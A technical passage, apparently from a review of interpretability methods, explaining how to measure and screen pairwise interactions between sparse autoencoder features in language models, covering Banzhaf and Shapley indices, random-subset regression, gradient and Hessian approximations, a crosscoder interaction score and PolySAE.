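The Shapley index gives more weight to backgrounds that are nearly full or nearly empty, so it is better at detecting backup among many features. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap are useful when the scores have to add up to a total effect, such as when dividing a model's answer among its features and their pairs. Reporting the intact contrast alongside the chosen average shows readers whether the background matters.

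### The cost of exact scores

Computing any of the four indices exactly takes 2^K runs per prompt, one for each subset of the K features. For K = 16, this is 65,536 runs per prompt, or about 13 million for 200 prompts.

Scoring a single pair exactly takes as many runs as scoring all 120, because the pair has 16,384 backgrounds with four runs each, which together cover every subset. Measuring the contrasts of all 120 pairs with everything else intact takes only 137 runs when the pairs share runs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which studies a variant of SAEs covering several layers at once, describes Shapley–Taylor scores as requiring exponentially more computation than its own measure of interaction.

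One way to reduce the computation is to study fewer features. For their text models, Dhamdhere and colleagues first used a gradient-based method to find a small set of influential words, then computed exact scores within that set. For SAE features, choosing the set by single ablations would be risky, because ablating A, B or C alone in the example has no effect. Ma and colleagues instead selected features by activation and estimated the pair terms from a random sample of subsets.

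Even an exact average covers only the backgrounds formed by the K chosen features. All other features stay in place in every run. If the experimenter studies A and B with 14 unrelated features and leaves out C, every background contains C, and the pair scores zero on all four indices.

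## Estimating many pairs at once from random subsets

An experimenter can estimate the averages for all 120 pairs of 16 features from a few hundred random subsets, instead of running all 65,536, because every run provides information about every pair. If each feature is kept independently with probability 1/2, a pair is in each of its four states (both kept, only A, only B, neither) in about a quarter of the runs. With 256 runs, that gives about 64 runs per state, across which the other 14 features vary. A regression then separates the effects of the different pairs.

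*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses the same approach for other parts of a model. It removes random sets of components and predicts the model's output by adding one effect for each component. Ma and colleagues applied the approach to SAE features and added a term for each pair of features.

### The design

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features at one layer and position and drew 384 random subsets of them. For each subset, they removed the features outside it and recorded the readout. They then used 256 of the subsets to fit two models by least squares:

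first-order: y ≈ c + Σ βᵢxᵢ

pairwise: y ≈ c + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ γᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the subset keeps feature i and 0 otherwise. The first-order model has 17 coefficients, and the pairwise model has 137 (a constant, 16 single effects and 120 pair terms). The pair term γᵢⱼ is a contrast that the model assumes is the same on every background. The remaining 128 subsets tested the predictions.

The main experiments cover 18 settings, one for each combination of three language models and six behaviours. The behaviours are copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun for the subject of a biography, completing a fact from the CounterFact dataset, naming the person who receives something, and comparing numbers. With 1,000 prompts per setting, measuring the residuals at one layer of each model took about 6.9 million runs, compared with the 1.2 billion that exact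 averages would have taken.

### The share of variation left unexplained

Ma and colleagues summarise each fit by its SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR:

SARᵣ = (mean squared error of the best model of order r) / (variance of the readout over random subsets)

SAR₁ is the share of the variation that single-feature effects cannot explain, and SAR₂ is the share still unexplained after adding pair effects. In the AND network from the first section, the readout is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The readout's variance over the four equally likely states is 3/16. The best first-order model predicts 0.75 with both features, 0.25 with either one and −0.25 with neither. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16 and SAR₁ is 1/3. Single-feature effects therefore explain two thirds of the variation even in a pure AND, as they do in the OR.

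The main theorem connects SAR to the pair contrasts. If Ī is a pair's contrast averaged over all backgrounds and V is the variance of the readout, then

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = Σ Ī² / (16V)

where the sum runs over all pairs. The proof starts by giving each feature a code of +1 when kept and −1 when removed. For each pair, multiply the two codes. The product is +1 when both features are kept or both are removed, and −1 when only one is kept. Over random subsets, all these codes and products are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1.

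Because they are uncorrelated, the best coefficient for a pair's product is the average of the readout times the product. On any fixed background, the four states are equally likely, so this average is

[y(AB) − y(A) − y(B) + y(none)] / 4 = I/4

and averaging over backgrounds gives Ī/4. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, so the pair contributes (Ī/4)² = Ī²/16 to V. A first-order model misses this part, and a pairwise model captures it.

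The same argument gives a factor of 1/4 for a single feature's average effect and 1/64 for a three-way interaction. A pair whose contrast is as large as a single effect therefore adds a quarter as much variance. The factors also depend on the probability of keeping each feature. If that probability is 0.75, the factor for pairs falls from 1/16 to about 1/28.

Squaring removes the sign of the contrast, so SAR cannot distinguish backup from joint dependence. If a pair's contrasts cancel across backgrounds, its interaction counts as an interaction among three or more features.

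### How many subsets the fit needs

A pairwise model with 137 coefficients needs at least 137 subsets, and a fit with only slightly more is unstable. Ma and colleagues refitted the model with fewer subsets and tested it on the same held-out subsets. The table shows averages over the 18 settings, and I have added the "predicted" column, which is explained below. The last column gives the number of settings where the pairwise model ranked the held-out subsets better than the first-order model did.

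| Subsets used for fitting | Condition number | Unexplained share, pairwise | Predicted | Rank correlation, pairwise | Settings improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 580 | 0.0307 | 0.0306 | 0.978 | 9 of 18 |
| 192 | 134 | 0.0152 | 0.0150 | 0.989 | 17 of 18 |
| 224 | 65 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 | 0.992 | 18 of 18 |
| 256 | 41 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 | 0.993 | 18 of 18 |

The condition number measures how unevenly the sampled subsets determine the coefficients. At 580, the variance of the worst-determined combination of coefficients is about 580 times that of the best-determined one. The condition number depends mainly on the number of subsets. For 137 coefficients and 256 random subsets, a standard formula for large random matrices gives about 42, close to the measured 41. With 512 subsets, the formula gives about 10.

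With n subsets and d coefficients, fitting error also inflates the reported residual by an expected amount of about d/(n − d − 1) times the true residual. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives this result for normally distributed inputs and proves a nearly identical lower bound for any inputs. The readouts here are deterministic, so the "noise" in the pairwise fit consists of interactions among three or more features.

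For the pairwise model, the extra error is 6.2 times the true residual with 160 subsets and 1.2 times with 256. The "predicted" column assumes a true residual of 0.0042, chosen to match the last row, and reproduces the other three rows almost exactly. The true pairwise residual is therefore probably less than half the reported one. For the first-order model with 256 subsets, the extra error is only about 7% of the true residual.

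The correction makes the pairwise model look better. If pairs account for 70% of the first-order residual in the reported figures, the true share is probably about 85%. For number comparison at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, the reported pairwise residual of 10% would fall to about 5%. The correction also explains the last column. With 160 subsets, the pairwise model has a lower squared error than a first-order model only if pairs account for at least about 84% of the first-order residual. With 256 subsets, they need to account for only about half.

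Ma and colleagues caution against treating the pairwise residual as a precise estimate. They rely instead on rank fidelity, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual readouts across subsets. When they drew five new sets of 384 subsets for the same prompts, the pairwise residual typically varied by 18% and rank fidelity by 0.16%.

Much of this steadiness comes from the scale, because a correlation near 1 can rise only slightly, while a small residual can easily change by a fifth. Between 224 and 256 subsets, the residual fell by 17% and the rank correlation rose by only 0.14%, but the correlation's distance from 1 shrank by 16%, from 0.0085 to 0.0071. The pairwise model ranked subsets better in all 18 settings in each of 20 random splits into fitting and test data, which is stronger evidence of stability.

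### How additive the effects were

The table gives the median first-order residual across prompts. The main experiments use the middle layer for Gemma and Llama and the later layer for Mistral.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layers 9 / 22 / 29 | Mistral-7B, layers 8 / 24 | Llama-3.1-8B, layers 8 / 21 / 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.112 / 0.037 / 0.012 | 0.177 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.045 / 0.256 |
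| Verb agreement | – / 0.037 / – | – / 0.024 | – / 0.031 / – |
| Choosing a pronoun | – / 0.035 / – | – / 0.049 | – / 0.082 / – |
| Completing a fact | 0.172 / 0.053 / 0.076 | 0.266 / 0.055 | 0.282 / 0.077 / 0.092 |
| Naming the recipient | 0.226 / 0.042 / 0.073 | 0.127 / 0.015 | 0.215 / 0.042 / 0.177 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.205 / 0.021 / 0.064 | – / 0.042 | 0.323 / 0.056 / 0.215 |

At the main layers, the residuals range from 0.015 to 0.082, so a first-order model explains at least 92% of the variation for the median prompt. But these layers are unusually additive, and the residuals at the earliest layers are higher, between 0.11 and 0.32. In Gemma and Llama, the residual is also lower at the main layer than at the last layer in seven of the eight cases measured at both.

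For copying, facts and recipients, the residual fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons. It rose only for copying in Llama, from 0.200 to 0.256. In all nine, pairs recovered a larger share of the residual at the latest layer than at the earliest. Less computation remains after a later layer for features to interact in, which may explain part of the trend. Consistent with this, arbitrary mixtures of the features, described below, also became more additive in eight of the nine comparisons.

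Attention heads can show the opposite trend. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) removed random sets of heads from groups of three layers in a version of Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in the deeper groups.

The residual also depends on how many features the experimenter studies. In Gemma-3 1B, studying the 20 most active features instead of the 6 most active raised the residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. The number of pairs per feature nearly quadrupled, so the residual would have grown faster if all features interacted equally strongly.

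### Comparing SAE features with mixtures of them

Low residuals might reflect only the later layers, which could be nearly affine for any set of directions. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same space and have the same sum, so keeping all of them or none of them gives the same activation vector as before. For three contributions u, v and w, one such replacement is

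(−u + 2v + 2w)/3, (2u − v + 2w)/3, (2u + 2v − w)/3.

The weights form a rotation matrix, and Ma and colleagues drew eight random rotations for each of 100 prompts per setting. The SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 settings, and in all 33 combinations of model, behaviour and layer in the depth experiments. The gap varied widely:

| Setting | SAE features | Rotations | Prompts where SAE features were more additive than the median rotation |
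|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, choosing a pronoun | 0.024 | 0.141 | 98% |
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 | 100% |
| Gemma, naming the recipient | 0.021 | 0.024 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 | 54% |

The last row is effectively a tie, since 100 coin tosses would often give at least 54 heads. In most other settings, the difference is too large and consistent to be chance, so both the choice of directions and the later layers matter.

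However, the SAE features' advantage may come from the different states that rotation puts the model in, rather than from the features' meaning. In the example above, keeping only the second and third mixtures gives 4/3 of u, and keeping only the first gives −1/3 of u. With 16 features, roughly a third of random subsets leave a given original feature below zero or above its full contribution. Removing SAE features never produces these unnatural states, which could themselves make the mixtures' effects less additive.

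Uneven feature sizes could also produce a gap. If one feature has by far the largest effect, removing SAE features mostly switches that feature on and off, and a first-order model can fit any two values exactly. After rotation, the same feature takes many intermediate values, so a curved response appears as an interaction. A useful control would compare random directions of the same lengths as the SAE contributions with their own rotations. A similar gap would suggest that uneven sizes are responsible.

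Choosing an SAE for accurate reconstruction does not solve the problem of predicting joint effects. Across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, prompts with worse reconstruction did not have more errors in the predicted direction of joint effects. These errors were more common on prompts with a higher SAR₁, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. Part of that correlation arises because Ma and colleagues computed SAR₁ and the errors from the same test subsets.

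### Why pairs matter when effects are mostly additive

Adding pairs raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996 and improved it in all 18 settings. Ma and colleagues also used the first-order and pairwise predictions to pick the test subset with the highest predicted readout. On average, the first-order choice fell short of the true best by 2.7% of the range of readouts, and the pairwise choice by 0.5%.

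The extra coefficients alone do not explain the improvement. Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 terms for randomly chosen triplets, repeating this 50 times per prompt. The pairwise model ranked subsets better than the median triplet model in all 18 settings.

These gains can occur even when a first-order model already explains most of the variation. Ma and colleagues prove that a small residual limits a model's ranking errors, if each error is weighted by the squared difference between the two subsets' readouts. A model that puts two subsets in the wrong order must misestimate the difference between their readouts by at least the size of that difference, so large reversals require large prediction errors. Adding pair terms mainly improves the ordering of subsets with similar readouts, which is often what matters when choosing among the best candidates.

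SAR₁ can also be small when additivity fails badly, because the fitted first-order model uses each feature's average effect with about half of the other features missing, rather than its effect when ablated alone. Suppose each of 16 features has an average effect of 1 and every pair has a contrast of +0.1. The single effects contribute 16/4 = 4 to the variance, and the pairs contribute 120 × 0.01/16 = 0.075. SAR₁ is therefore 0.018, near the low end of the measured range.

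In the intact model, however, removing one feature also removes its interactions with the 15 others, so the readout falls by 1 + 15 × 0.1/2 = 1.75. The 16 single removals add up to 28, but removing all the features together lowers the readout by only 16. Summing the single-ablation effects would therefore overestimate the joint effect by 75%, although the first-order fit explains 98% of the variation.

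The example assumes that all contrasts have the same sign. If positive and negative contrasts were evenly mixed, the effects of the single removals would sum to about 16, and SAR₁ would still be 0.018. SAR₁ alone therefore cannot show whether the effects of single ablations add up to the joint effect. In the DNABERT-2 experiment of Tzanakakis and colleagues, for example, the fitted first-order model predicted much better than the sum of the measured single effects.

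### A test with steering directions

Ma and colleagues also fitted both models to combinations of steering directions from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). *CorrSteer* selects features whose activation during generation correlates with correct answers, then adds each feature's decoder direction, multiplied by its mean activation on correctly answered questions.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, steering Llama-3.1-8B with one feature in each of 31 layers raised accuracy from 32.1% to 34.7%. Steering with only the five features that each improved accuracy on its own raised it to 35.1%. This selection rule doesn't measure interactions, so it would discard a feature that helps only in combination with another.

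Ma and colleagues chose the 16 features with the highest published correlations, each in a different layer. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions for 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations, and used half of these for fitting.

| Model | Unexplained share | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise | 0.389 | 0.779 |

The first-order residual in the steering test is about eight times the largest one at the main layers in the ablation experiments. The two are not directly comparable, because the steering test spans 16 layers and scores each answer as right or wrong, and that scoring can produce interactions even if the effects add in logits.

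After correcting for fitting error, the residual would be about 0.62 for the first-order fit and 0.28 with pairs included. Pairs would then account for more than half of the first-order residual, and interactions among three or more directions would still produce over a quarter of the variation. These estimates are rough. In a smaller experiment with the same 16 features and 256 combinations for fitting, the first-order residual was 0.78 rather than 0.64, and the expected fitting error explains little of that difference.

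Results for individual subjects varied more. The rank correlation rose in ten of 14 subjects, including chemistry, where it went from 0.32 to 0.71, but it fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. The pairwise model had the larger residual in five subjects, including law, mathematics and physics. Adding pair terms could never increase the residual if the number of combinations were unlimited, and fitting error is large enough to explain all five cases. Each subject also had only 100 questions, so accuracy could change only in steps of one percentage point.

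### What it takes to name individual pairs

All these results judge the 120 pair terms together. The same SAR₁ of 0.018 could come from 120 pairs with contrasts of 0.1 or from a single pair with a contrast of about 1.1. To name the pairs responsible, an experimenter needs a standard error for each term. For the average contrast of one pair, it is approximately

4σ / √(n − d − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the readout that the pairwise model leaves unexplained. In the example with 16 features, suppose that interactions of three or more features add 0.42% to the variation, as estimated above. With 256 subsets, the standard error is then about 0.05. A contrast of 0.1 is only two standard errors from zero, and a pair would need a contrast of about 0.17 to pass a Bonferroni correction for 120 tests. About 670 subsets would give an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of 0.1.

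Bootstrapping the subsets estimates these standard errors poorly, because resampling 256 subsets with replacement yields only about 162 different ones, so each refit would be nearly as unstable as the fit with 160 subsets. It is safer to draw new subsets and check whether the same pairs stand out, then confirm those pairs with the direct four-run test on several backgrounds.

This would identify interactions on one prompt. In the ablation experiments, the 16 most active features change from prompt to prompt, so a given pair may appear in only a few fits. A general claim about a pair requires prompts on which both features are active, and both must be included in every fit. The steering experiment uses the same 16 features throughout, so it is better suited to identifying specific interacting pairs.

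The choice of features and subsets also limits what the fit can detect. A less active feature outside the top 16 may affect the readout more than a very active one inside it. As with exact averages, backup from outside the set can hide an interaction, and removing half of the features at once may create interactions absent from the intact model. Ma and colleagues found that pairs still improved the rankings in all nine settings where they kept each feature with probability 0.75, but they edited only one position throughout.

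Better sampling can make the estimates more precise. *CUBE* (2025) lists several designs, including one that runs each subset and its complement. Adding the two readouts cancels all single effects and three-way interactions, so they no longer affect the pair estimates. But 256 runs give only 128 such sums for 121 remaining coefficients, so this design needs more runs.

Coin tosses are also poorly suited to estimating Shapley scores, because they rarely produce the nearly full and nearly empty subsets that matter most for those scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) analyses a design in which every subset size is equally likely. For 16 features and a simple weighted average of the readouts, its formula implies that estimating Shapley scores this way takes about three times as many runs per pair as estimating Banzhaf scores with coin tosses.

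Least squares becomes impractical with hundreds of features, since 300 features have 44,850 pairs. *SPEX* (2025) instead assumes that only a few interactions are large and searches for those. It uses the +1 and −1 codes because each coefficient then averages over many runs, which keeps small errors from growing. Terms that equal 1 only when all the features in a group are present can amplify them.

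Butler and colleagues reduce the number of runs further by assuming that a large group of interacting features usually contains smaller interacting groups. In two tasks where they removed words or parts of images, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one feature from a strong interaction also interacted strongly. They fit decision trees to the random runs and extract the interactions from the trees. At their budgets, 300 features would take roughly 5,000 to 20,000 runs. The method works less well when a group of features interacts but its smaller subsets do not. Neither study tested SAE features.

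## Choosing pairs when the dictionary is large

Random subsets work for tens or hundreds of features, and Ma and colleagues limited each fit to the 16 most active ones, but SAE dictionaries usually have thousands. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs, so an experimenter needs a low-compute way to choose which pairs to test.

### The cost of testing every pair

To trace one Geneformer layer exhaustively, Kendiukhov removed each of 4,065 features in 20 cells, which took 17.7 hours on an Apple M2 Max laptop. Those features form 8.26 million pairs, so removing every pair at the same rate would take about 36,000 hours, or four years.

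That estimate counts only one run per pair, because pairs share the unaltered and single-feature runs. Repeating all four runs for every pair would take about 144,000 hours. It also reflects that Kendiukhov restarted each run from the edited layer, so each passed through only the last 12 of the model's 18 layers. Restarting this way saves more time when the edited layer is later in the model.

Restarting can save much more computation in a language model where information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, because an edit at the last position of a prompt leaves every other position unchanged. The experimenter can store the intermediate results for those positions and recompute only the last one, which cuts the work for a 100-token prompt by a factor of roughly 100. Batching sends many edited copies through the remaining layers at once, which makes better use of the processor but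 doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

Testing only features that are active on the same input reduces the number of runs the most. Kendiukhov's SAEs keep 32 features per token, which form 496 pairs. Testing every pair at one position takes 529 runs: 1 baseline, 32 for single features and 496 for pairs. For 200 inputs that is about 106,000 runs, only 30% more than the 81,300 in the exhaustive tracing of single features.

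Testing every pair of features in the dictionary on enough inputs takes far more computation than testing every pair active on a single input. Suppose 32 of 16,384 features are active on each token, and all features are active equally often and independently of one another. Two given features would then be active together on about one token in 260,000. Testing every pair on 20 such tokens would take about 5 million tokens and 2.7 billion joint ablations.

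A complete map of pairwise interactions would also describe only one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. If the two features in a pair recurred independently, only 9% of pairs would exist in both dictionaries.

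### Features that are active together

The simplest way to screen pairs is to count how often two features are active on the same token. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this for SAEs of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. A few features are active on very many tokens, so raw counts would pair them with almost every other feature. The researchers therefore used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. They then dropped the weaker links until no connected group had more than 200 features, which left most features not linked to any other.

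Some of the remaining groups seemed to combine meanings. In Gemma, a feature for "some of" and another for "all of" were both active on phrases such as "many of". Other groups reflected ambiguity. Several features for different uses of "how" were active when the use was unclear. Groups were smaller in wider SAEs, so this screen's results depend on dictionary size.

Features that are active together need not interact, since later layers may just add their effects. A pair that rarely occurs can still interact strongly when it does. Jaccard similarity can also miss pairs in which one feature is much more common than the other. If one feature is active on every tenth token and another on one token in 1,000, always together with the first, their similarity is only 0.01. The pair would rank near the bottom, even though the rare feature might depend completely on the common one.

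Co-activation is therefore more useful for checking whether a pair has enough shared tokens to test than for ranking pairs.

### Ranking single features by their gradients

A second screen shortlists features with large estimated effects and tests only the pairs among them. Removing a feature's contribution u from the activation vector changes the readout by about −g·u, where g is the gradient of the readout with respect to that vector. One backward pass through the model gives g, and estimating the effects of all features in the layer then takes almost no additional compute.

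*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) used such estimates to find the features behind verb agreement. Excluding the early layers, about 100 features and error terms explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Shortlists of those sizes contain 4,950 and 124,750 pairs. The estimates were accurate for most features but too small in the earliest layers. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the original and replacement values, a method called integrated gradients, improved them considerably.

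Ranking features by gradient-based attribution also gives a better shortlist than ranking them by activation. OpenAI ranked the features of a misaligned model by differences in attribution and by differences in activation. The top 100 by attribution included more features that could steer a model's behaviour towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation did.

A gradient can badly underestimate an important component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an attention head in GPT-2 that ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by its gradient estimate, so a shortlist of the top 20 by gradient would have left it out.

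A shortlist based on gradients is especially likely to miss pairs of features that back each other up. Suppose the readout is min(1, 0.8a + 0.8b), with a and b as in the toy networks. With both features kept, the sum is 1.6, which is above the cap of 1, so small changes to either feature have no effect and both gradients are zero. Removing one feature lowers the readout from 1 to 0.8, and removing both lowers it to 0. The contrast is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.6, but both features would be at the bottom of the gradient ranking. In the AND network both gradients are 1, so the shortlist favours pairs in which both features are needed over pairs that back each other up.

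Integrated gradients computed for one feature at a time give A and B a score of 0.2 each, which is the correct effect of removing either alone. Shrinking both features together gives each a score of 0.5, which is high enough to show that they matter. But an experimenter who doesn't yet know the pair has to shrink all the active features together, which takes the model far from its usual state.

### Estimating the contrast from second derivatives

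First derivatives rank features, but second derivatives can estimate the contrast itself. Let f(h) be the readout for activation vector h, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at h. For small contributions u and v,

f(h − u) ≈ f(h) − g·u + ½uᵀHu

f(h − v) ≈ f(h) − g·v + ½vᵀHv

f(h − u − v) ≈ f(h) − g·u − g·v + ½uᵀHu + ½vᵀHv + uᵀHv

The pair contrast is f(h) − f(h − v) − f(h − u) + f(h − u − v). The constants, the gradient terms and the terms in one feature alone all cancel, leaving

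I ≈ uᵀHv.

Using this formula doesn't require building H. Differentiating g·u with respect to h gives the vector Hu, and the dot product of Hu with each other feature's contribution estimates A's contrast with that feature at the same layer. Zhang and Wang, who use these Hessian-vector products to correct estimates for single components, say that measuring the terms between n components would take on the order of n² products. For features in the same layer, n products are enough, because each product gives the estimates for one feature paired with all the others.

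The approximation can fail when the edit is large. Zhang and Wang tested it on the effects of replacing single components in the recipient-naming task. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For the last column, they divided each edit into five smaller steps.

| Model | Gradient only | One second-order step | Five steps |
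|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia, a single second-order step more than doubled the error. Estimates of pair contrasts have the same weakness because they use the curvature at one point to approximate the effect of completely removing two features.

*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) describes a more basic problem with ReLU networks. They are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Averaging the Hessian over nearby points also gives zero, because all the interaction happens at the bends, where the second derivative doesn't exist. In a language model with ReLU neurons, the Hessian would still reflect attention and normalisation but would leave out the neurons' bends. Many recent models avoid the strict form of this problem by using smooth activation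 functions, but a sharp, smooth bend can still be too far from h to affect the curvature there.

One common remedy replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus. Torop and colleagues instead smooth the whole network's output by averaging it over random changes to the input, and estimate the smoothed network's Hessian from gradients alone. They tested both methods on a small network in which the interaction differed across four regions around a point and averaged 2.5. Their method gave about 2.5 at nearly every level of smoothing, while SoftPlus did so only over a narrow range of levels.

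For pairs of features, there is a simpler alternative. Remove A, compute the gradient again, and compare it with the original:

I ≈ [g(h) − g(h − u)]·v

The first gradient estimates what B adds when A is present, and the second estimates what B adds when A is absent. This formula uses the full removal of A and approximates only the removal of B. It also works for piecewise-linear networks, because the gradient changes when removing A crosses a bend. In the backup example, the gradient for B is 0 with A present and 0.8 with A removed, so the estimate is −0.8. The true contrast is −0.6, and the Hessian estimate is 0.

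This method still misses some backup. If the readout were min(1, 1.2a + 1.2b), removing A would leave the sum at 1.2, which is still above the cap. The gradient for B would remain zero, so the estimate would also be zero, although the contrast is −1.

The next table compares the costs per input, in units of one forward pass, counting each backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | 32 active features | 300 active features |
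|---|---|---|
| One gradient, single features only | 3 | 3 |
| New gradient after each single removal | 99 | 903 |
| Hessian-vector product for each feature | 160 | 1,500 |
| Joint ablation of every pair | 529 | 45,151 |

With 32 active features, testing every pair directly takes only about five times as much compute as the least demanding approximation, so screening by derivatives is hardly worth the errors it introduces. With 300 active features, which is plausible when the experimenter edits many positions, direct testing takes 50 times as much compute as that approximation.

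If each feature interacts with only a few others, even fewer gradients may be enough. *Algorithms for Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions* (2016) changes many variables at once in a random direction. The resulting change in the gradient combines each variable's interactions with all the others, and a method that favours sparse solutions can separate these interactions after enough measurements.

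The experimenter also has to combine scores from different inputs, and positive and negative scores can cancel. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) considers averaging the absolute values of the second derivatives. Of the three methods it compares, this one has the fewest false negatives and the most false positives. That is a reasonable trade-off for a screen, because later joint ablations can rule out false positives but can't recover pairs the experimenter never tested.

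### The crosscoder interaction metric

*Interactions between crosscoder features*, published in June 2026, derives a score that takes less compute from the weights of individual neurons. A crosscoder is an SAE shared across layers. It computes one list of feature activations from the activation vectors of several layers, then rebuilds each layer with its own set of decoder directions. The main experiments used a 1,536-feature crosscoder for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories.

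The score applies to the model's feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers. Each neuron in such a layer takes a weighted sum of the activation vector, applies an activation function and adds its output to the vector in a fixed direction. If w_k holds the input weights of neuron k, feature j contributes

p_kj = z_j (w_k · d_j)

to the neuron's input, where z_j is the feature's activation and d_j its decoder direction before the MLP. The dominant feature is the one with the largest contribution in absolute value. It can differ between neurons and between tokens. When feature i is dominant, its interaction with another feature j at that neuron is

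M_k(i, j) = ‖o_k‖ × |p_kj| / N

where ‖o_k‖ is the length of the neuron's output weights and N adjusts for the typical size of the activation vector in that layer.

The formula comes from an attempt to prove how well a model performs without running its full computation on every input. The proof simplifies each neuron by letting it respond only to its dominant feature. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so ignoring feature j can change the neuron's output by at most |p_kj|. Multiplying by ‖o_k‖ bounds the resulting change in the activation vector.

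M is therefore a limit on a possible error, not a measure of change in the model's output. Suppose a ReLU neuron has no constant term, its dominant feature contributes 3 and a second feature contributes 1. The neuron's output is 4 with both features, 3 with only the first, 1 with only the second and 0 with neither, so the contrast is 0. If the second feature contributes −1 instead, the outputs are 2, 3, 0 and 0, and the contrast is −1, even though M is the same in both cases.

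The formula also omits the dominant feature's strength, and two features that are both non-dominant at a neuron get no score there, even if they interact at that neuron. The ranking also seems to favour strong features. In the crosscoder trained without a penalty on interactions, one feature, for conflict and plot twists in dialogue, appears in all nine of the highest-scoring pairs.

The main advantage of M is that the computation it requires grows only linearly with the number of active features. The study compared it with Shapley–Taylor scores, which require far more computation. Even with sampling and code more than 100 times faster than a standard library, the comparison was practical only for single features and pairs. Ablations guided by the two scores gave qualitatively similar results. But the study computed the Shapley–Taylor scores from each neuron's output, so this agreement is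 only weak evidence about effects on the model's final output.

A screen could also calculate the contrast at each neuron directly. The crosscoder has about 20 active features per token, which form 190 pairs, and evaluating a neuron's activation function four times per pair requires no extra runs of the model. This would distinguish the two cases in the example above, though it would still leave out everything after that neuron.

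The study also used a version of the score as a penalty during training, to push each neuron's input towards a single feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total absolute input. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with about 25% more error.

The researchers then kept only the dominant feature at each neuron of the model's second layer, on every token, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. With a moderate penalty to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature, the dominant features alone retained 63% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. A penalty five times as strong halved the performance of the full reconstruction in that layer.

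The penalty works less well on some models. In a small network trained to do modular addition, each neuron needs at least two components, a sine and a cosine, and reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. This suggests that training can remove interactions that come from the choice of dictionary, but not those that the model's computation requires.

These results show that M is useful for training crosscoders, but the study never compared it with pair contrasts from joint ablation, so whether it ranks pairs by their effect on the output is untested. M also covers only MLP layers, so it misses interactions through attention or normalisation. The models were also small. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction looked similar in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, but the study analysed interacting pairs only in TinyStories models.

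### Dictionaries with built-in pair terms

Another approach is to train an SAE that represents interactions explicitly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for pairs and triplets of features to the decoder. With pairs only, the reconstruction is

ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼcᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is a direction that the decoder adds when features i and j are both active. Learning a separate direction for each of 134 million pairs would be impractical, so all the pairs share a small number of underlying directions (64 is enough in practice). For GPT-2, this makes the SAE only about 3% larger.

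The length of cᵢⱼ is a score that can be computed for every pair without running the model. Among the 10,000 most active features of the GPT-2 SAE, 292,361 of about 50 million pairs had a non-negligible score. One of these pairs joined a feature for "star" to one for "coffee" on the word "Starbucks". Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate 70,000 pairs, and 12% scored above 0.9 for matching the combined meaning of their features.

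The scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often two features are active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of feature activations in an ordinary SAE. The pair terms therefore contain something other than co-activation counts. But random numbers would also have a correlation near zero, so this result alone does not show that the scores identify interactions.

A pair term and a pair contrast also describe different parts of the model. The pair term corrects the reconstruction of one layer's activation vector, which earlier layers produce, while the contrast depends on how later layers respond. If the vector is exactly u + v and a later neuron computes an AND, the decoder needs no pair term, but the contrast is +1. If the vector instead contains an extra direction c whenever both features are active, and later layers only add, the pair term is large, but subtracting u and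 v gives a contrast of zero.

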